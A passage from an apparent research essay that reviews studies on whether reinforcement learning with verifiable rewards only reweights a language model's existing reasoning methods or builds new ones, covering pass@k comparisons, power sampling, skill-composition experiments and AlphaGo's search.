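The models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a collection with many physics questions, the largest base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME at least once. Its trained counterpart solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a block of about 50 programming problems,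 the trained model solved 20, and the model it started from solved 19 of those.

Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it during training. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved.

| Training steps | Practice problems, 1 attempt | Practice problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
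|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The range of problems the model could solve shrank slightly, even among those it was practising. Between steps 150 and 450 of training, its score on new problems rose by about 3 points with one attempt per problem but fell by more than 4 points with 256 attempts.

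However, the base model's lead is less general than Yue and colleagues suggest in their summary. They trained the same model with six reinforcement learning algorithms. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, all six trained versions solved slightly more problems than the base model when given 256 attempts per problem (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%).

They tried several ways of preventing the loss. Making the trained model's output more random, until its entropy matched the base model's, helped only a little. Increasing the group size from 8 attempts to 32 improved the score at 128 attempts, but the base model still scored higher. A KL penalty as small as R1-Zero's made that score much worse, which is surprising because the penalty is meant to keep the model close to its starting point.

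Yue and colleagues call the pretraining prior a "double-edged sword". A language model has vastly more possible outputs than a Go program has moves, so without the prior it would almost never earn a reward. But an attempt that strays far from the prior is usually nonsense, so training makes such attempts even less likely. Imitating a stronger model avoids this problem. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model, whatever number of attempts the two were given.

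### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

Pass@k counts correct answers even when the reasoning behind them is faulty. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that this explains much of the range of problems base models appear able to solve. Their stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. They used a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters to judge each chain several times.

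They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR. The base model caught up under ordinary pass@k, as before, but under the stricter measure the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was much less clear on MATH-500 and another competition set, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

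Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding only the answer can improve reasoning. Suppose a tenth of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, while faulty reasoning does so 20% of the time. In a large GRPO group, sound attempts have an average advantage of about +1.4 and faulty ones about −0.2, so training favours sound reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. The proof assumes that sound reasoning gives the right answer more often than faulty reasoning. They accept that this assumption can fail when a bias in the base model happens to give the right answer.

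Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection by reading solutions to the hardest problems each model could solve. The base model had at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of 25 school arithmetic problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems. The trained model did no better, with 23 of 25 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, but the automatic judge may also have been too strict, because it had to reject incomplete reasoning and so may have failed some base-model solutions that only skipped steps.

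Even if the judge was right every time, the result is stronger evidence against Yue and colleagues' claim about range than against the premise about reweighting. A base model that reasons soundly about a problem once in 5,000 attempts has an 81% chance of never doing so in 1,024 tries. Training could still have sampled that reasoning and reinforced it.

### Sharpening without training

If training only strengthens what the base model already favours, a developer could get the same effect without training anything. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with a technique called power sampling. It raises the base model's probability p(x) for each complete output x to a power α and rescales the results:

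p_α(x) = p(x)^α / Z,

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of writing solution A and a 20% chance of writing each of three others. With α = 4, which Karan and Du found worked best, the chance of A rises to 84%.

The usual way to make a model less random is to lower its temperature, which sharpens the choice of one token at a time. This can steer the model away from A. If the other three solutions all begin with the same word, that word starts 60% of the outputs, so a low temperature favours it.

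Nobody can calculate Z over all possible texts, so Karan and Du approximate the sharpened distribution. Their program writes part of a solution, picks a random position and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps either the new version or the old one, favoring the one to which the base model assigns a higher probability. Repeating this takes about nine times as many tokens as one ordinary answer, but needs no checker or reward. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B got right.

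| Method | MATH-500 | Programming | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Lower temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO, trained on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

In mathematics, lowering the temperature alone recovered two-thirds of GRPO's gain, and power sampling recovered 87%. With many attempts, power sampling kept the base model's range, while the GRPO model fell behind. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a sampler that is 7 to 40 times faster and did at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons.

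Unlike power sampling, reinforcement learning takes account of reward, so it can make an unlikely output more likely if that output scores well. Power sampling only widens the existing gaps in likelihood. With α = 4, an output that starts out 1,000 times less likely than another ends up a trillion times less likely. If reinforcement learning worked the same way, there would be much less reason to worry about strange plans.

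### One token in 25

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, observe that the sharpened distribution differs from the base model's mainly at a few points where the base model is uncertain. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, find that the useful effects of reinforcement learning also occur mainly at a small share of tokens, but that sharpening does not reproduce those effects.

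The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its average accuracy on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then ran the base and trained models side by side on the same text. The base model wrote the text, but wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, the researchers inserted the trained model's token and the base model continued from there.

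The insertions made up about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% confidence interval: 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, the same procedure recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models. The table compares the procedure with simpler changes to the base model on the AIME problems.

| What wrote the solution | Average accuracy | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
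| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, using the base model's own top token wherever the two models disagreed | 14.7% | 51% |
| Base model, with the trained model's token wherever they disagreed | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The trained model habitually opened with "Alright, I have this problem". Making the base model start with "Alright", with no further intervention, recovered over a third of the gain from training. One word can't teach a model mathematics, so "Alright" probably prompted the base model to write the kind of long, careful solution it had already seen with this opening.

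The change is small as a share of the text, because the base model can write 96% of a solution and still do almost as well as the trained model. It is larger when counted per solution, because these solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the length of the base model's own. Each therefore contained about 250 insertions, and every insertion changed the text from which the base model continued.

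Each inserted token also differs, by construction, from the base model's most likely token. Using the base model's most likely token at the points of disagreement raised accuracy by only 1.5 points beyond the effect of "Alright", while using the trained model's token raised it by 5.2. Training therefore did more than make the base model's most likely tokens even more likely.

Power sampling did poorly here, possibly for the same reason. On MATH-500 it raised this model's accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while the trained model reached 84.4%. On the 2024 AIME it did no better than ordinary sampling, and on the 2025 AIME it did about as well as always taking the most likely token.

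These results look worse than Karan and Du's partly because Zhang and colleagues' ordinary sampling already used a fairly low temperature. The procedure also worked poorly on long solutions. On the AIME problems, the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%. An exact version of power sampling might do better, but the comparison between the two models' preferred tokens doesn't depend on it.

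Zhang and colleagues examined the inserted tokens in 38 successful solutions to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Three-quarters of the insertions were ordinary changes of wording, and only about 2% were opening or pause words such as "Wait". The trained model had learned where a pause was useful. In one solution, its "Wait" came just after a total and led to a check for double counting. When the researchers instead inserted "Wait" into the base model's text by a fixed rule, accuracy fell to 4.5%.

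Choices like these can combine into a solution that the base model would hardly ever write. Suppose a solution depends on ten choices and the base model makes each one correctly 30% of the time. It will get all ten right about once in 170,000 attempts. If training raises each chance to 90%, the solution appears in 35% of attempts. The whole solution was outside the base model's effective support, even though every step was common from the start.

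Zhang and colleagues did not show that this happened. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. The combination of the two solved 67.5%, significantly more than the trained model, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The trained model's choices evidently allow a wider range of solutions than it produces by itself.

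### Learning when to use a method

Venhoff and colleagues reached a similar view from models' internal activity. They closed about 76% of the gap between base and trained models by nudging the base model towards the right kind of step at the right moment. Checks on two of the models showed that both the kind of step and the timing mattered. Choosing the kind of step at random closed only 20% to 28% of the gap. Nudging at random moments closed 28% for the larger model and made the smaller one perform worse than it did without nudging.

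The average combines very different results for smaller and larger models. The nudges closed about 88% of the gap for the two smaller models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but about 65% for the two larger ones, with 7 and 32 billion. On the two harder sets of problems, they closed only about half the gap for the larger models. The evidence that reinforcement learning teaches only timing is therefore weakest for larger models on harder problems. The nudges may also have carried over a little of what the trained model had learned, because the researchers fitted them to predict its tokens.

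The same technique closed only 11% of the gap for models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and about 20% for QwQ-32B, which learned by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues infer that imitation teaches new kinds of reasoning steps, though they acknowledge that their technique may work less well on these models. Many released reasoning models go through both stages, so the 76% figure doesn't apply to them.

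In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model the methods it could use, so they could directly observe which one it chose. The problems used arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 10, as hours do on a clock. To keep the model from relying on ordinary arithmetic, they replaced the digits with arbitrary symbols that changed from problem to problem. Given a list of operations, the model had to find either the result from the starting number or the starting number from the result.

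The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to teach two strategies. The forward strategy applies the operations in order, which suits the first kind of problem, and the backward strategy undoes them from the end, which suits the second. Either strategy can solve either kind, but the less suitable one requires setting up and solving an equation. One model learned only the forward strategy, one only the backward strategy, and one a random mixture. The researchers then trained all three on longer problems with GRPO.

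| Strategy taught | Accuracy on longer problems before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

Within about 40 training steps, the model that knew both strategies learned which one suited each kind of problem. Training also made it better at carrying them out. The backwards-only model improved only in this second way. Its accuracy at finding the starting number rose from 38.9% to 96.0%, but it remained bad at the other kind of problem. Neither single-strategy model discovered the strategy it lacked.

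This is clear evidence for the premise about reweighting, with one complication. Qwen's pretraining data probably included many explanations of how to undo a series of operations, but fine-tuning on the forward strategy seems to have made that method so rare that GRPO, with eight attempts per problem, did not bring it back. If so, reinforcement learning selects among the methods that are reasonably likely when it begins, which can be far fewer than those in the pretraining text.

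Krishnamurthy and colleagues also gave the model problems that linked several smaller ones. When fine-tuning had included two-part examples, GRPO extended the skill to problems with three to five parts. Without such examples, GRPO produced no improvement, although the model could do each part separately. In the artificial task described earlier, by contrast, reinforcement learning assembled whole procedures from pieces. The results may differ because the model in that task, unlike this one, already produced some weak short sequences before reinforcement learning.

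Reinforcement learning does not always select the best method. Krishnamurthy and colleagues contrast their result with *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025), which found that models that had seen several output formats in pretraining settled on one under reinforcement learning, and not necessarily the one that performed best.

### Formatting first, then some reasoning

Some of what reinforcement learning selects has little to do with solving problems. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model through 600 steps of GRPO. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can often interpret. The features that grew strongest corresponded to things like paragraph breaks, mathematical notation and the start of a new step.

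Training rewarded only correct answers inside a specified marker. The share of responses with a correct answer inside the marker rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, but the share with a correct answer in any format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. The model had mostly learned to put answers it could already find into the required format. When Du and colleagues strengthened the same features in the base model without training it, 19.2% of its responses had a correct answer inside the marker.

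Training for another 2,000 steps had a larger effect, with accuracy regardless of format reaching 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the base model. Du and colleagues describe this as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. Judging from the percentages, the test appears to have had about 120 problems, so chance may account for some of the gain.

They then asked whether the base model could have solved the new problems anyway. With a different Qwen model, they found 29 school arithmetic problems that the trained model got right but the base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token. Given 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all 29.

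This result is not decisive because the problems were not hard for the base model, which solved them 23.5% of the time on a single attempt and 60% within four. RLVR made moderately likely solutions more reliable, but the experiment does not show where the gains from the additional 2,000 steps came from, because Du and colleagues ran that training on the other model.

Their comparison with prompting is more informative. Showing a base model a few worked examples raised its accuracy in school arithmetic from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% it reached after reinforcement learning. On the harder MATH-500, examples raised it only from 36.0% to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after reinforcement learning. A few examples can produce most of the gain from reinforcement learning on easy problems, but much less of it on hard ones.

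### Small models and short runs

All of these experiments used open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues say the field relies on models of this size because RLVR is expensive. Frontier training runs are not public, so outsiders cannot test what the strongest models' base versions would solve in thousands of attempts.

Selection could explain more or less of the gain from reinforcement learning as models get larger. A larger base model probably has more methods for training to select from, and Venhoff and colleagues found that larger base models already seemed to have more of the steps that imitation teaches. But their technique explained less of the gain from reinforcement learning in the larger models they tested.

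A short training run may also look like pure selection only because it ended before any rare method appeared. Yue and colleagues' own 450-step run included about 460,000 attempts, compared with R1-Zero's 5.3 million. A method with a one in a million chance of arising per attempt would have had a 37% chance of turning up during the shorter run and a 99.5% chance during the longer one.

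## Evidence that reinforcement learning builds methods the base model lacked

Even when a trained model solves problems that its base model never did, researchers struggle to show that its method is new, because nobody can search all of an ordinary model's pretraining text for something similar. Azwar Abdulsalam, Nishil Patel and Andrew Saxe of University College London avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, the artificial-task experiment described earlier. They generated all of the pretraining data themselves, so they knew every kind of step it contained.

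### A puzzle with known rules

The task is to rewrite strings of letters. Each of 20 letters can expand into certain longer strings, and each of those strings can contract back into its letter. In one of the paper's examples, *a* expands to *qs*, *q* to *nd* and *s* to *iq*. A solver who starts with *ndiq* can reduce it to a single letter in three steps:

1. Contract *nd* to *q*, which gives *qiq*.
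2. Contract *iq* to *s*, which gives *qs*.
3. Contract *qs* to *a*.

The researchers pretrained a small model on random chains of expansions and contractions that had no goal. They then used GRPO to train it to contract a string to a particular letter. An attempt earned 1 if it was in the right format and ended on that letter, and 0 otherwise. The reward did not depend on whether the steps in between followed the rules.

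The model had to write out the whole string before and after each step, using at most 256 tokens. The shortest solution that uses only the original rules fits within this limit at difficulty 1, but it is one step too long at difficulty 2, two steps too long at difficulty 3, and so on up to difficulty 5. From difficulty 2 up, the model therefore cannot solve the problems just by applying the original rules more reliably.

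A model can save space by merging steps. It could go straight from *qiq* to *a*, merging two successive contractions, or from *ndiq* to *qs*, making two separate contractions at once. The pretraining data contained no merged steps. Because the rules are fixed, a program can check whether any step is an original rule, a valid shortcut made from several rules, or invalid, such as *qiq* to *b*.

### From known steps to shortcuts

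Abdulsalam and colleagues gave the pretrained model 1,024 attempts at each of 80 test problems, with 16 problems at each of five difficulty levels. It solved ten problems at difficulty 1, three at difficulty 2, one at difficulty 3 and none at difficulties 4 and 5. All 32,768 attempts at the two hardest levels failed, so the model's average success rate there was probably below 1 in 10,000. After reinforcement learning on only difficulties 1 to 3, it solved some problems at difficulties 4 and 5 within 16 attempts.

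The improvement came in phases. At first, training mainly strengthened the original contractions. Shortcuts that merge successive steps became more common from around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered the original steps by about iteration 12,500. Shortcuts that make separate contractions at once appeared later. The model found new step-merging shortcuts fastest around iteration 10,000. By the end of training, most of the step-merging shortcuts it used were ones it had used before, so it was drawing on a stock of procedures rather than finding a new one by chance for each problem.

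In its first few thousand iterations, the experiment produced only stronger versions of known steps. This suggests that some of the evidence for pure selection, the view that reinforcement learning only picks among methods the base model already had, may come from training runs that ended too soon.

The shortcuts still had to appear in the model's attempts before training could reinforce them. Since pretraining contained only original rules, the first shortcuts were presumably slips in which the model skipped a line it would normally have written. Most such slips break the rules, so the outcome depended on how training separated the valid ones from the rest.

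### Why training on successes alone did worse

The researchers compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate only its own successful attempts. Both methods used the same problems and reward. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but levelled off, while GRPO kept improving and ended well ahead on the hardest problems.

Rejection fine-tuning failed even though the model it produced tried many steps that were not in the original rules. Most of those steps were invalid. A successful attempt can contain an invalid step that happened to do no harm, and rejection fine-tuning teaches the model to copy the whole attempt. GRPO also learns from failures, so it favours a step only if the step is more common in successes than in failures. For example, if an invalid step appears in half of the successes and three-quarters of the failures, GRPO makes it less likely,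 whereas rejection fine-tuning trains only on the successes, half of which contain the step.

Abdulsalam and colleagues point out a limit to this explanation. With unlimited samples and very small updates, the two methods would push the model in the same direction. They differ only because real training repeatedly uses small groups. That may be why rejection fine-tuning did so well at the start.

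### What pretraining had to supply

The researchers then varied how likely contractions were relative to expansions in the pretraining data, which changed both how many contractions the model saw and how often one followed another. Shortcuts never reliably emerged during reinforcement learning when the data had few contractions, but they emerged earlier and became more common when it had more.

To find out whether the number of contractions or their order mattered, they made another dataset with about as many contractions as one of the successful versions, but scattered them among the expansions. A model pretrained on this data did about as badly as one that had seen far fewer contractions. So the model needed to have seen the known steps in connected sequences, although nobody had shown it a shortcut or a complete solution.

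This supports the premise that reinforcement learning mostly reweights. It shortened sequences that pretraining had made likely, but did not invent the idea of contracting several times in a row. Where pretraining had not made such sequences likely, reinforcement learning produced little that was new. However, a language model that has read millions of worked solutions has seen many kinds of connected steps, so this dependence on pretraining may not restrict it much.

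### The same test on a pretrained model

Each shortcut in the letter puzzle is a fixed string of letters, so the model might have memorised the ones that worked. To test this, Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment on simplifying logic circuits, using Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters.

An XOR gate outputs true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. B XOR B is therefore always false, and A XOR false is A. People normally simplify A XOR (B XOR B) by removing one gate at a time, but a shortcut gives A in one step. The researchers replaced the names of the gates with arbitrary symbols, so that Qwen could not rely on what it had already learned about them, and changed the variable names in every problem. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach it what the gates did and how to remove them one at a time. They then trained it using GRPO with a limit of 128 tokens.

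Before GRPO, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit within the limit, but it rarely solved longer ones even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty with only 16 attempts. Each of these solutions used at least one valid shortcut and contained no invalid steps. The table shows how often the model correctly applied four shortcuts on circuits where they could be used. Fine-tuning had not demonstrated any of them.

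| Shortcut | Required during GRPO? | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| A XOR (B XOR B) becomes A | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| A AND (B XOR NOT B) becomes A | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| A OR (B XOR B) becomes A | No | 7 of 9 |
| (A AND B) OR A becomes A | No | 0 of 11 |

The model had learned operations that work with any variables, and it extended them to one case that training never required. That case closely resembles the first two, because in all three, part of the circuit always has the same value and can be removed. The last shortcut works differently, and the model never used it.

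All four are ordinary facts of Boolean algebra, and people often skip steps like these. Reinforcement learning therefore gave the model procedures that it had almost never used on this task but that are familiar to humans. These procedures also omit lines that a reader might want, which can make the reasoning harder to follow, though less so than the language drift that Sullivan and Koller expected on new tasks.

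### Combining known functions

An earlier experiment reached a similar conclusion with less control over what the model already knew. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, 2025) taught Llama-3.1-8B 25 functions that change a string of letters. For example, one removes repeated neighbouring letters and another removes vowels, so applying them in that order to "tiheass" gives "ths". The functions had meaningless names, and the model saw their definitions only while generating examples for the first stage of training. Afterwards it had to remember what each name meant.

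In the second stage, the team trained copies of the model by reinforcement learning on different problems and tested them on functions left out of that stage. A copy trained only on single functions solved about 90% of single-function problems, but under 25% of problems that combined two functions and almost none that combined three. Copies also trained on pairs improved from about 5% to 30% on combinations of three and from 1% to 15% on combinations of four, although their training included no combinations that long. Rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs never raised accuracy above 2.6% on combinations of three.

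Yuan and colleagues also tested the claim by Yue and colleagues that base models catch up with trained models when given enough attempts. The base model did catch up on problems involving one or two functions. On problems involving five, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. They argue that averaging results over easy and hard problems can hide a new skill, because the base model's success on easy problems after many attempts offsets its failures on hard ones.

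The training also changed the kind of mistake the model made on combinations of three functions. Before training, it ignored the combination altogether in more than half of its answers, often applying just one of the functions. After training, it never did this, and most of its remaining errors came from getting an individual function wrong.

The skill also carried over to Countdown, the number puzzle described earlier. The team taught a model basic Countdown, then trained it by reinforcement learning only on strings. Practice with pairs of functions raised its accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%, while practice with single functions raised it only to about 20%. A model that had not first learned basic Countdown did not improve.

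Combining functions may not have been new to Llama, which had surely read many programs with functions inside other functions. Abdulsalam and colleagues make this objection, and the errors partly support it. Llama may have learned to ignore half of a short expression during the first stage of training, which consisted of more than 100,000 examples with a single function each. Reinforcement learning may then have restored an old ability rather than built a new one.

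In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) drew Countdown solutions as trees in which each branch is a smaller calculation that the model can reuse. Reinforcement learning led to correct solutions with tree shapes that had not appeared in training. The model mastered balanced shapes like (a + b) × (c − d) before long chains of nested operations, and it still struggled when the nesting was on the right, as in a − (b − (c − d)).

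### Starting from no successes at all

In all these experiments, the model could already solve some of the easier problems, so training had successes to learn from. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, started with problems the model had never solved. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about building factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a programming language for it. In one group of puzzles, the factory must accept only tapes containing a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts.

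Ordinary GRPO produced no improvement because every attempt scored zero. The team then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. Performance improved at first but soon stalled, with complete solutions still very rare. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then jumped to nearly 100%.

Partial credit is a practical answer to the discovery problem because it can lead a model step by step towards a solution it would almost never write in one go. But it failed on a harder group of puzzles, where the model never found a complete solution. Training first on a related group of puzzles also worked, but only if they required similar reasoning. Puzzles about recognising patterns prepared the model for the colour sequences, while puzzles of similar difficulty about comparing numbers did not.

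Sun and colleagues say the game calls for unusual strategies, but they also compare it to building finite automata, simple machines that computer science students learn about early. The solution in that language was new to the model, though the idea behind it may not have been.

Their other test suggests a limit. They trained the same model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, with separate practice on features such as gravity and moving walls. Its success rate rose from almost zero to between 60% and 70% on several combinations of features it had not practised together. But it stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of insight, such as noticing that a particular starting position makes the ball repeat its path forever. *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier study of mathematics problems by some of the same researchers, likewise found accuracy near zero in most cases where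 the solution needed a new strategy.

### Larger models and contrary results

Experiments in 2026 extended the work on combining skills to larger models. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins pairs of problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. The table compares models trained by reinforcement learning on separate problems with models trained on joined pairs. The test used chains of three problems, which neither group had been trained on.

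| Parameters | Trained on separate problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These gains are large, but the models trained on separate problems could already solve many of the chains. The results show that practice at combining skills carries over to longer combinations in larger models, but they don't show that it produces methods the models lacked. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports, as Yuan and colleagues do, that practice on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks, and adds that practice on combined tasks also improves the individual skills. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), models that had seen only chains of three functions became much better at the single functions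 after reinforcement learning, and gained more on new combinations than on ones they had seen.

In two other studies, reinforcement learning did not teach models to combine skills they had learned only separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model learned to link problems only if fine-tuning had included two-part examples, a result they say is in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) had models of up to 32 billion parameters write programs that transform coloured grids, using 119 basic operations. Models fine-tuned on single operations and then trained with GRPO produced no programs that combined two.

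Fine-tuning on examples of two combined operations helped, provided that the examples needed both. Flipping a grid left to right and then top to bottom doesn't need two operations, because one half-turn gives the same result. After fine-tuning on examples that needed both, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 18.3% of new two-step problems within 64 attempts, compared with 0.6% after fine-tuning on examples that didn't. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then added about 2 percentage points at 64 attempts and nothing measurable at 256 or more, and it did not extend the skill to three or four operations.

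The studies probably disagree because their models started with different abilities. Llama could already solve some combinations of two functions when Yuan and colleagues gave it enough attempts, and Abdulsalam and colleagues found that shortcuts emerged only after pretraining on connected steps. Ma and Anand's models almost never combined two operations after learning them singly, so GRPO had almost nothing to reinforce. Starting ability doesn't explain everything, because Ma and Anand's models still failed to progress to longer programs after learning to combine two operations.

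### ProRL and the twenty-step objection

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) made the boldest claim for novelty. They developed ProRL, the long training recipe that Wu and colleagues later tested, and concluded that reinforcement learning can find "genuinely new solution pathways entirely absent in base models" if it runs long enough on unfamiliar tasks. Their evidence was that the trained model solved problems, particularly artificial puzzles, on which the base model failed completely.

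Byrnes objected that the paper's graphs stop at 256 attempts, which is too few to show that the base model would fail "regardless of the number of attempts". Wu and colleagues ran tests with thousands of attempts, and their results support his objection on most problems, though not on Boxnet.

Byrnes's main objection would apply even if the base model never succeeded. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will get all 20 right about once in 10²⁰ attempts, too rarely to observe. If training raises the chance for each step to 95%, the model will succeed about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Training has made a practically impossible problem fairly easy, but the base model could already take every step, so Byrnes would not call this a new pathway. He added that he had only skimmed the paper and might have misunderstood its argument.

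A large gap in pass@k does not by itself show that a model has learned a new method. Someone who stops making slips in long multiplication can solve problems they used to almost always get wrong, using the method they learned at school. A sudden rise in accuracy can mislead in the same way. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained a model to determine whether the number of ones in a string of 50 bits is odd or even. A quarter of its pretraining examples worked through the string bit by bit, and the rest gave only the answer. After pretraining, when the model always chose the most likely next token, it skipped the working and did no better than chance. A little reinforcement learning raised its accuracy to 100%. Before this, about a quarter of its sampled answers already contained the correct working, so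 reinforcement learning had only made a known method more common.

Byrnes's example leaves out how training could raise the chance of getting each step right. If a complete solution turns up once in 10²⁰ attempts, a run as long as R1-Zero's has about a 1 in 19 trillion chance of containing one. The model would have to learn the steps elsewhere, for instance on problems with only two of them. It would solve these 1% of the time, so about 15% of GRPO groups of 16 attempts would include a success. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model capable of a 20-step solution before it has ever produced one, as long as easier problems lead up to it.

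The example also fits badly with Byrnes's estimate of how little reinforcement learning contributes. Going from 1 in 10²⁰ to 36% takes about 65 bits of selection, compared with 10 in his earlier illustration. Byrnes can reply that longer solutions are also much harder to produce from random text, so imitation still supplies most of the total selection. That may be true, but the distance that matters for safety is still the distance from the base model.

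### What counts as a new method

Byrnes's objection doesn't apply to the letter puzzle in the same way, because a model that performed every original step perfectly would still run out of space on the harder problems. It had to do something different, and the record of its steps shows that it did. Both this result and the logic circuits support the conclusion that reinforcement learning can do more than make a model reliable at steps it already takes. A strict version of the reweighting premise, that training never adds a method, is therefore false.

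Whether the shortcuts count as new methods depends on how broadly we define a method. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, define a strategy as the broad, reusable procedure behind a solution, as opposed to its wording. In the letter puzzle, the model followed the same broad procedure before and after training, which was to keep contracting until one letter was left. A shortcut from *qiq* to *a* is a new step within that procedure. But the model's method changed a great deal if we define it more narrowly, as the list of moves the model makes.

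Comparing a model's solutions before and after training, on problems short enough for it to solve both times, can show whether it learned a new method. It has acquired a method it practically lacked if it now uses an approach it almost never used before and uses it again on other problems, whereas a model that uses the same approach with fewer mistakes has become more reliable. This test is better than looking at the model's effective support, because by that measure Byrnes's 20-step solution counts as new even though training changed only the error rate.

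By that standard, training can assemble new methods out of familiar steps, but the methods in these experiments are unsurprising. The valid shortcuts in the letter puzzle and the circuits produce only results that the known steps could also produce, and the models mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of idea. The shortcuts were mostly valid partly because of the task. In the letter puzzle, an attempt with an invalid step could still earn full reward, and GRPO discouraged such steps only because they were more common in failed attempts. If invalid steps could reliably satisfy the checker, the same comparison between successes and failures would have made them more common.

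## What discoveries in Go and mathematics show

The methods that models assembled in the small experiments would not have surprised a person. A harder test is whether stronger systems have found methods unknown to experts who had studied the same problems for decades. Go is a useful first case because DeepMind built one program that learned from human games and another that did not.

### Go with and without human games

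DeepMind trained AlphaGo in two stages, much as developers now train a reasoning model. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes both. The team first trained a network on about 30 million positions from strong players' games, until it predicted the human's next move 57% of the time. A copy then played against earlier versions of itself and learned from its wins and losses.

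AlphaGo did not simply play the move its network preferred. It explored many possible continuations, and at each position in this search it followed the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Here Q is the move's average result, P is the probability the human-trained network gave it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of times the search has tried any move from that position, and c is a constant, which the team set to 5. The last term is a bonus that is larger for moves that people are likely to play and that the search has rarely tried. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. If P is 1 in 10,000, the bonus for an untried move is only 0.005 after 100 tries of other moves, but about 0.16 after 100,000. A long enough search will therefore try the move, and if the results are good, the move's high Q will lead the search to keep trying it.

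In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game astonished the commentators, and it estimated the chance that a human would play there at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won that game and took the match 4–1. Human games had influenced which moves it considered first, but its search could still lead it to choose a move that humans would rarely play.

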